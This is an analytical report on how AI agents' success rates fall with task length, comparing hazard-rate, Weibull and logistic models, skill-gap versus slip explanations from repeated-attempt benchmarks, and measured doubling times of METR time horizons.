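The argument works well for the whole period since 2019. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks really take twice as long as METR estimates, there were 14 doublings and the growth rate is off by less than a tenth. The argument works much less well for recent models, because going from a two-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes only two doublings. If the eight-hour tasks really take 16 hours, there were three doublings, and if they take four hours, there was one. Kwa credits Cunningham with pointing out that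 such an error could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

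## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

A 50% horizon is a single point on the curve that relates an agent's success rate to task length. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different odds of finishing a ten-minute task or a forty-hour one, and anyone deciding which work to delegate needs to know those odds. Several researchers have fitted curves to METR's results, and the curves differ mainly in how the risk of failure changes as tasks get longer.

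Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, expresses this risk as a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. The hazard rate of a radioactive atom stays constant, while that of a car part rises as the part wears out. For an agent, time is measured in human working time, so its hazard rate is the chance that it fails during the next minute's worth of human work.

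### A half-life for each agent

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate stays constant. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this was enough to explain METR's results. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon *H*, and it completes a task of length *T* with probability

P(success) = 2^(−*T*/*H*)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by running for twice as long. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

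Counting steps gives the same curve. Suppose every hour of human work contains *m* steps, and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε. A task of *T* hours then has *mT* steps, and the agent gets them all right with probability (1 − ε)^(*mT*), which shrinks by the same factor with every added hour. The half-life is about 0.693 / (*m*ε) hours.

Ord also argued that if success does decay this way, tasks probably consist of many parts that all have to go right, and agents are probably not very good at recovering from mistakes. He called this indirect evidence, and he had not formally tested the curve's fit. Instead, he drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others.

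One of Ord's checks was the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which is 0.32 if the hazard is constant. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error. But the typical ratio in METR's data, about 0.2, is even further below 0.32.

Human success rates fell much more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 0.4% (one half to the eighth power), but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling people of different abilities would produce a slower decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

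### Hazard rates that decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(*T*/*H*)^*k*)

When the shape parameter *k* equals 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rate rises as the task goes on if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. When *k* is 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

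Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, which Ord later summarised as about 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. *k* did not correlate with model size. The curve's scale parameter, which sets the overall level of hazard, improved by orders of magnitude from older models to newer ones, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 it was close to the human level. As agents improved, the whole curve stretched but its shape changed little. Hamilton warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for early models that failed almost every task.

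The analysis persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because *k* was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve always lets it fit at least as well.

For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means a lower success rate on tasks shorter than the horizon and a higher one on longer tasks. If a person with a *k* of 0.37 and an agent with a *k* of 0.6 both have a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the agent completes 84% of one-hour tasks to the person's 74%, but only 20% of 40-hour tasks to the person's 31%.

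It is unclear whether agents are becoming more like people in this respect. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its *k* to be close to the human value. Hamilton's estimate of *k* was instead close to the values for other agents, which Ord found puzzling. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, compares the slopes of logistic curves and finds that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with people, but describes the trend as noisy. Results from one model are probably not enough to decide between these readings.

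### What the decline might mean

Hamilton inferred the falling hazard rate by comparing short tasks with long ones, as if a short task were the opening stretch of a long one. These curves use only the final outcome of each run, not the moment at which it went wrong, so they don't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes once it gets through the early part of a task. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same pattern.

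A constant error rate per step would also produce a *k* below 1 if longer tasks contain fewer steps per hour. Suppose the number of steps grows as human time raised to the power *b*, as in the calculation of human working time above. The chance of getting every step right then follows a Weibull curve exactly, with *k* equal to *b*. For example, an agent with a constant error rate per step would show a *k* of 0.6 if tasks ten times as long had only about four times as many steps. Hamilton's result therefore counts against a constant hazard rate per hour of human work, but not necessarily against a constant error rate per step.

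The difference affects how much an agent gains from making fewer errors. When the hazard rate is constant, dividing it by some factor multiplies every horizon by that factor. Ord says in the web version of his 2025 essay that this holds whatever the shape of the curve, but it does not hold in general. On a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, halving the hazard rate at every point makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, and doubling every horizon requires cutting the hazard rate by only about a third. If *k* is low because long tasks have fewer steps per hour, modest reductions in error lengthen horizons more than Ord's rule suggests.

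Some of the decline may also be an artefact of badly measured task lengths. If a task labelled as one hour takes people four, agents will fail it more often than its label suggests. Errors like this, in both directions, flatten the success curve and lower *k*. According to METR's March 2026 comparison of curves, about 80% of its experts' time estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so this effect could be large.

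METR tried to correct for the noise by adding more, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, its uncorrected Weibull fit gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.5. The corrected horizons, 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes, imply a *k* of about 0.66. By this estimate, noise explains only part of the decline in hazard. METR considers the correction very uncertain.

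### Three curves for one agent

The third curve is METR's own logistic. Its slope averages 0.6, which means the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. When the slope of such a curve is below 0.693, the hazard rate falls throughout the task, so METR's fits were already some evidence against a constant hazard rate before Hamilton's analysis.

The table applies all three curves to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

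| Curve | Success on 1-minute tasks | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 99.9% | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 99.6% | 3 minutes | 2.0 hours | 23% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 98.5% | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |

Under constant hazard, the 99% horizon is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145, of the 50% horizon *H*. When *H* is 10 hours, that is about 9 minutes. The Weibull curve raises this fraction to the power 1/0.6, giving 0.00086, or about 31 seconds. On the logistic curve, a 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires halving the 10-hour task length 7.7 times, to about 3 minutes.

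The horizons the curves predict differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and about 17 at 99%, and the gap keeps widening beyond that. Raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by 10 under constant hazard, by about 14 on the logistic curve and by about 46 on the Weibull.

The parameters matter as much as the choice of curve. Raising *k* to 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, lengthens the Weibull's 99% horizon from 31 seconds to over 5 minutes. METR's logistic fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.41. With that slope, the logistic curve gives the hypothetical agent a 99% horizon of 16 seconds, shorter than the table's 31-second Weibull figure. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic's, compared with one sixth here. A *k* of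 0.51 would reproduce Ord's ratio.

The curves give implausible results when extrapolated far enough. For example, a person with a 10-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is too short to read the instructions.

### Which curve fits best

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 models. Each curve fitted better for seven of them, and an analysis that pooled the models slightly favoured the logistic. Both curves have two adjustable numbers, and they nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the informative data lie. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible apart from the data. That preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that would persuade someone who doesn't share it.

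In a harder test, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope between models is noise. Using the shared slope lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8 and raises its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 96. The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the other curves.

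Drew Nguyen and William Fithian improved on the shared-slope curve by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Their two models had better average scores on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy they used. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which lie in a range where success rates barely fall as tasks get longer. The hazard rate is therefore close to zero in that range, and it rises again for longer tasks, a pattern none of the three simple curves can reproduce. But for the strongest agents, the two models' curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope logistic.

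The choice of curve matters much less for the growth of 50% horizons. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* points out that many different curves produce the same exponential trend.

Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) separates a task's difficulty from its length, which gives "80% success" two possible meanings. An agent might have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or it might complete 80% of all tasks of that length. The second standard is stricter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a horizon of 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

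Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, since its curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, and that he didn't know why Moss's figure was so low. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If so, Moss's 0.8 minutes is too low, but careful analysts' estimates still differ more than tenfold at a success rate for which METR routinely publishes horizons.

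### Why the data cannot settle the 99% horizon

To tell the curves apart where the agent is most reliable, researchers have to count rare failures. On one-minute tasks, the hypothetical agent fails 1.5% of the time under the Weibull, 0.4% under the logistic and 0.1% under constant hazard. In a hundred such tasks, it would fail about once or twice under the Weibull, perhaps once under the logistic and probably never under constant hazard. METR's entire suite has only 228 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

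Running the same tasks more times adds little information about success rates, because an agent tends to get the same result on a task each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts by one agent at one task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent and success depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60%. A precise estimate therefore needs new tasks.

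In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If each range covers a factor of four in length, covering METR's span of one second to 30 hours would take nine ranges and about 2,700 tasks, twelve times as many as METR has now. For failure rates near 0.01%, Hamilton thought it would take more than 10,000 tasks to distinguish the Weibull model from the logistic.

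The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly scored, no agent can score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon comes out as zero. The tasks would have to be diverse too, because a benchmark of near-identical tasks may not include the kind that an agent fails at in real use.

METR also cannot safely use the middle of the curve to infer the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and each such failure flattens the fitted curve. To show the effect, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

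METR also tried a version of the logistic that allows for a 0.5% chance of failing even trivial tasks, a figure loosely inspired by research on human slips. For the agent in the table, this cuts the 99% horizon from 3 minutes to 80 seconds. If that chance were 1% or more, the agent would have no 99% horizon. The 50% horizon would hardly change in either case.

### Claims about reliable long work

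According to Kwa's note, some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long such work can be. Kinniment and colleagues estimate 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. With the parameters in the table, the 99% horizon corresponding to 27 hours would be 23 minutes under constant hazard, 8 minutes on the logistic curve and 84 seconds on the Weibull. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires that level of reliability.

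This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If the doubling time is seven months and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, as Ord calculated in 2025. The delay is about six years under the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, and about four and a half under the logistic. Faster doubling would shorten all three delays in proportion.

These delays assume that the curve keeps its shape. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That is fairly weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Hamilton's finding that *k* did not change as models improved also supports METR's view. But if the curve flattened, with *k* falling from 0.6 to 0.5 while an agent's 50% horizon doubled from 10 hours to 20, the agent's 99% horizon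 would fall from 31 seconds to 15.

A company that needs 99% reliability on its own ten-minute jobs can avoid choosing a curve by running the agent on 300 varied examples and counting the failures. The same test is far more expensive for day-long jobs. A skilled person would need more than a year just to do 300 eight-hour tasks once each.

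## Failure at the hardest part of a task

An agent may fail a long task because it lacks the ability to do one part, rather than because it makes a mistake on one of many steps. On AXRP, David Rein described a METR task based on a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The agent must find two different inputs that produce the same code. Researchers have published attacks on the original algorithm, but the agent has to know which ones apply and how to adapt them. Rein thought the task demanded expertise more than a long series of actions. An agent without that expertise will fail even if it rarely makes mistakes.

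The hardest-subtask model, also called the weakest-link model, treats every task this way. A task has *N* parts of varying difficulty. An agent with ability *a* can do every part up to that difficulty and none beyond it, so it succeeds only if its ability matches the hardest part. Let *F*(*a*) be the share of all possible parts that the agent can do. If each task is a random selection of parts, the chance that all *N* are within reach is

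P(success) = *F*(*a*)^*N*

This is the compounding formula with *F*(*a*) in place of step accuracy. An agent that can do only 99% of parts completes half of all 69-part tasks, and so does an agent that can do every part but makes a random error on 1% of them. A chart of success against task length looks the same for both.

Such charts can therefore hide a missing skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of METR's tasks between two and four hours long. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a few security-contest problems caused this because they required a skill the model lacked. With so few tasks of that length, a model that lacks one skill can appear unable to complete long tasks in general.

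### Repeated attempts at the same task

Running an agent several times on the same task can distinguish between the two models. Suppose two agents each complete 50% of two-hour tasks. The first fails at random, so in five tries it completes about 97% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). The second always completes the same half, so after five tries it has still completed only 50%.

The table adds two agents that lie between these extremes. All four succeed on half of their first attempts.

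| Agent | Solved within 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Has chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, has a 50% chance on the rest | 50% | 58% | 66% | 67% |
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks near its horizon split into thirds in roughly the same way as the third agent's. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have had both successes and failures over six attempts, compared with none if GPT-5 had failed only on parts beyond its ability.

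Neither model is right by itself, but the hardest-subtask model explains more of this result. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, differences between tasks would account for two thirds of the variation in its results and luck for the other third. With only six attempts per task, the differences between tasks look somewhat larger than they are. An agent with a 90% chance on a task will pass all six attempts 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it solved every time.

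Newer benchmarks also report repeated runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in ordinary office and technical software. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on the rules that govern video games. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models 50 jobs at two simulated banks and counted an attempt as a full pass only if it met every requirement.

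| Agents and tasks | Attempts per task | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR tasks near its horizon | 6 to 8 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| 22 models on Toolathlon | 3 | 65.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max on *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 37.5% | 34.7% | 27.8% |
| Four models on *Bank-World* | 8 | 25.5% | 63.0% | 11.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more attempts give an agent more chances to produce a mixed result. Still, none of them fits purely random failure. Qwen-3.8-Max succeeded on 45% of its attempts. If its chance of success had been 45% on every task, it would have solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 9% every time. It actually solved 62.5% at least once and 27.8% every time.

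METR's result is better evidence than the others that some tasks contain a part too hard for the agent, because METR's tasks were all of similar length. An agent with a 1% error rate per step will fail a 1,000-step task on almost every attempt, even if it is capable of every step. In a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks, some of the "never solved" ones may therefore just be long.

Agents with similar success rates can differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. Half of the *Bank-World* tasks involve a simulated colleague who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. On these 25 tasks, Grok 4.7 succeeded in 36.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 42.5%. Grok solved 22 of the tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, while Sol solved 14 at least once and five of those in all eight.

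Rupawalla also calculated how often two attempts at the same task would both succeed. For Grok the figure was 16%, close to the 13% expected from its success rate if attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard. For Sol it was 36%, twice the 18% expected on the same assumptions. Grok's failures were spread almost randomly across tasks, while Sol usually got the same result each time it attempted a given task.

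These results also suggest that agents' abilities don't fall on a single scale. Sol had the higher success rate, but Grok solved at least eight tasks that Sol never did. Tasks that look easy to a person can also be hard for an agent. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini 4 Argon got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven. All fifteen failures produced the same wrong payments, apparently because the agents had left out a $275 debt owed to the partnership. Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly every time.

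If an agent makes the same slip on every attempt, such as leaving out a debt, the effect is the same as if it lacked a skill. In 173 single-assignment attempts, the agent reached the right decision but did not carry out all the required actions. Three of the 25 tasks accounted for 83 of these failures, which suggests that ordinary carelessness does not explain them all.

If missing skills cause many failures, a better model should reliably solve some tasks that its predecessor never could. METR found a few such jumps between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Of the six public tasks that the older model did not always solve, success rose from 0% to 83% on one and from 0% to 100% on another. It rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three more, and stayed at zero on the last. Four of the six tasks have graded scores with a pass mark, so a modest improvement could have raised every attempt above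 the pass mark without any new skill.

### Evidence of slips

Mixed results show that an agent can do a task, but not what goes wrong when it fails. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had twelve models each attempt 73 emergency-procedure tasks three times in a simulated cockpit. Nearly 31% of the combinations of model and task had mixed results. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, the benchmark checked whether it had performed that step in either of its other two runs. Ten of the twelve models had done so for more than half of their omissions, so most of those models' omissions were slips on steps they could perform.

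Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same Toolathlon task. For each task, he listed the tools that most successful runs had used, then measured how closely each run's tools matched the list. Successful runs matched it better by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was undetectable halfway through a run and became clear only by the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

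Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually as small deviations accumulate. That would support step counting, with an error rate that rises as it did in the running-sum experiments. But an agent stuck on a hard part would also start trying unusual tools, so the deviations could be a result of failure as well as a cause. The runs differ by chance, which makes comparing them fairer than comparing different models, but the comparison doesn't show whether the deviations or the failure came first within a run.

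The two models can be combined by letting the agent's chance of success on each part fall gradually as the part gets harder. The agent then almost always succeeds on parts well within its ability, almost never on parts well beyond it, and sometimes on parts near its limit. A task has mixed results when its hardest part is near that limit, or when it has many parts that each have a small chance of failure. As the agent improves, tasks move from never solved to sometimes solved to always solved. The combined model fits the repeated runs better than either model alone, but it has more adjustable parameters.

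### How the hazard rate can fall when no agent improves

Differences between tasks could also explain the falling hazard rates in METR's data. Hamilton (2026) used Weibull fits and found the decline in every model. He took this to mean that agents "get better over time" within a task, but noted that length and difficulty are hard to separate in the data.

Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. For each hour a task would take a human, the agent has a 5% chance of failing on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Its overall success rate on tasks of *T* hours is the average of 0.95^*T* and 0.5^*T*.

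| Task length | Overall success rate | Chance of failing in the last hour, if the agent got that far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 hours | 49.1% | 14.8% |
| 5 hours | 40.3% | 8.2% |
| 10 hours | 30.0% | 5.1% |

The overall hazard rate falls by four fifths, though the agent never becomes more reliable on any task. It fails most of the hard tasks early, so the runs still going after several hours are nearly all on easy ones. In general, if λ is the hazard rate of a task, overall success is the average of *e*^(−λ*T*) across tasks. The overall hazard rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of λ among the runs that have not yet failed, so it stays constant only if every task has the same λ.

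Statisticians have known of this effect for decades. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing it in 1963. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 essay that every task could have a constant hazard rate even if the combined data did not show one. When he accepted Hamilton's result in 2026, he described the hazard rate as declining "as the task goes on" and did not mention this alternative.

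The shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is correct. A Weibull curve with *k* below 1 is identical to the curve produced by some mixture of constant hazard rates. The same is true of METR's logistic curve when its slope is 0.693 or less, and the average slope on METR's tasks is 0.6. For example, if hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*H*, the chance of success on a task of length *T* is *H* / (*H* + *T*), which is exactly a logistic curve with a slope of 0.693.

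Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help decide between these explanations. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an agent should do consistently better on some than on others, and GPT-5 does. Agents might also become more reliable as they work, but the results can be explained without assuming so.

The same averaging limits what repeated tries can achieve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that if tries are independent, the chance of failing every try at a given problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Yet the Pythia models' overall success rate across 128 maths problems improved only as a power law. The models had a tiny chance of success on some problems, and after many tries these made up most of the problems still unsolved.

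*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of problems with success chance *p* varies as *p*^(α − 1) when *p* is small, the share still unsolved after *k* tries falls as *k*^(−α). Cutting that share to a tenth takes ten times as many tries when α is 1, and a hundred times as many when α is 0.5. The agent that always solves the same half of the problems doesn't follow this power law, because its success chance on each of the others is zero.

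### How the distribution of difficulty affects growth

Under the hardest-subtask model, the 50% horizon, measured in parts, is about 0.693 / (1 − *F*(*a*)). How fast it grows depends on how fast 1 − *F*(*a*), the share of parts the agent cannot do, shrinks as ability rises. The table starts with an agent that can do 99% of parts and shows the effect of increasing its ability in equal steps.

| Gains in ability | Exponential tail: share halves each time | Fat tail: share falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | Upper limit on difficulty: share falls evenly to zero | 0.25% of parts always impossible |
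|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 parts | 69 parts | 69 parts | 69 parts |
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 92 | 111 |
| 2 | 277 | 208 | 138 | 158 |
| 3 | 554 | 277 | 277 | 201 |
| 4 | 1,109 | 346 | no limit | 233 |

If the number of parts falls exponentially with difficulty, each equal gain in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If it falls more slowly than that, the horizon keeps growing, but each gain multiplies it by less, because there are always more parts that are slightly too hard for the agent. If difficulty has an upper limit, growth accelerates as the agent approaches that limit, and the horizon becomes infinite once the agent reaches it. If 0.25% of parts stay impossible at any level of ability, the horizon can never exceed 277 parts.

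A bell curve has no upper limit, but its tail thins out faster than an exponential tail. Suppose the difficulty of a task's parts follows a bell curve, and an agent's ability starts two standard deviations above the average difficulty. If each tenfold increase in compute raises its ability by half a standard deviation, the horizon grows by successive factors of 3.7, 4.6, 5.8 and 7.3. Returns to compute then accelerate in the strict sense, which we would have no reason to expect from counting steps alone.

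But this result depends on how one measures ability. Stretching or squeezing the ability scale could turn the exponential column into the fat-tailed one, so the model is testable only when something independent, such as compute, fixes the scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain in ability, the exponential column becomes the power law derived earlier, and the horizon doubles with each increase. The formula also assumes that each task's parts are drawn at random, but hard parts probably cluster in hard tasks, which would make success fall more slowly with length than *F*(*a*)^*N* predicts.

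Training data may explain why the share of impossible parts shrinks. On this account, the time a person needs for a task is a rough measure of how many distinct challenges it contains, and an agent can meet a challenge if it has learned from enough similar examples. Developers have increased training data roughly exponentially, so if the share of challenges out of reach falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, horizons grow exponentially over time. That growth would slow if developers could no longer add relevant data as fast, and practice at programming would do little for agents in medicine or negotiation.

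The account is attractive because it ties the horizon to something developers control. It doesn't explain why the relationship should be a power law, though, and it leaves several things open:

- The same hazard rate could mean that an agent always fails on 2% of challenges or that it has a 2% chance of failing on each. Data about one and practice at the other might call for different training.
- The power could change. People learn new skills from far fewer examples than current models need, so a method that generalised better would reach more challenges with the same data.
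- Agents often succeed on borderline tasks when they reason for longer, without any new training data.
- Longer tasks may contain more repetition or more alternative routes to the goal, in which case human time overstates the number of distinct challenges in them.

The tail of subtask difficulty may also differ between kinds of work. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports a contrast between prose and programming that is consistent with a fatter tail in prose, but this contrast concerns rare items in text, not the difficulty of whole subtasks.

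### Fewer slips or new skills

According to Lee, an agent that lacks the ability to do a task needs a better model, while one that has the ability but fails on some runs needs closer control while it works, such as a monitor that restarts runs that are going badly. He estimates that restarting the worst third of Toolathlon runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

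The gain from each investment depends on whether failures occur on tasks the model sometimes solves or on tasks it never solves. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, removing every slip from those it sometimes solved would raise its success rate from about 50% to about 67%. Supplying whatever it lacked on those it never solved would instead raise the rate to about 83%. On Toolathlon, 85% of failed runs came from combinations of model and task with no success in three attempts. On *Bank-World*, only 43% of failures came from combinations with no success in eight attempts.

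The two benchmarks show that some agents would gain more from consistency and others from new skills. On *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks, Grok had already solved nearly every task at least once and would gain most from consistency, while Sol would gain more from new skills. A stronger model may improve both, since parts of a task near the limit of one agent's ability can be easy for the next. The benchmarks don't show that newer agents fail more through slips, because they differ in their tasks, models and number of attempts.

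Economists have a model for work whose parts must all succeed. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each worker performs one task with quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

value ∝ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

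One badly done part can therefore ruin everyone else's work, and a firm can't make up for it by hiring more mediocre workers. The gain from improving one part is proportional to the combined quality of all the others. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why small differences in skill can produce large differences in wages.

Step counting covers the case where every *q* is slightly below 1, and the hardest-subtask model covers the case where each *q* is either 1 or 0. Most work probably lies between them. For example, an agent might do 20 routine parts of a job with 99% reliability each and one hard part with 10% reliability.

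| Change | Success with the hard part at 10% | Success if a person does the hard part at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 81% |
| Halve the slips on the routine parts | 9% | 90% |

Halving the slips adds less than one percentage point while the agent usually fails the hard part, but nearly nine once a person takes over that part. Reducing slips and fixing the hard part each make the other more valuable, so a company that measured the value of reducing slips before fixing the hard part would greatly underestimate it.

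Handing the hard parts to people also limits how much labour a longer horizon saves. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

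## Measured doubling times, 2019 to 2026

When Kwa and colleagues published the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, an exponential curve fitted their data much better than the alternatives they tried, which METR says were a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). There was also a hint that growth had sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, points out that this was based on only six data points.

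By January 2026, METR had a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and results for models released up to November 2025. It calculated the trend from several starting years on both the original and new suites. The table also includes METR's first and latest results.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | × 3.3 |
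| January 2026 | Original | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | × 3.6 |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | × 4.6 |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | × 10 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | × 6.9 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |
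| November 2026 | Newer, harder tasks | Up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months | × 10 |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Horizons grow tenfold a year if they double every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. Starting from one hour, a horizon would reach 11 hours after two years at the slower pace and about 100 hours at the faster one. It would reach a working month, or 167 hours, after 4.3 years at the slower pace and 2.2 years at the faster one.

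*METR Time Horizons* also puts recent growth at tenfold a year, but bases this on the midpoint between doubling times of about three months (16-fold growth a year) and four months (8-fold). It estimates that two years at this faster pace left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace.

### The same models on different tasks

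The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. METR used slightly different sets of models for the two estimates, but it attributes the shorter doubling time to changes in the models' estimated horizons. These are the models for which it published both figures.

| Model | Released | Horizon on original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
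|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

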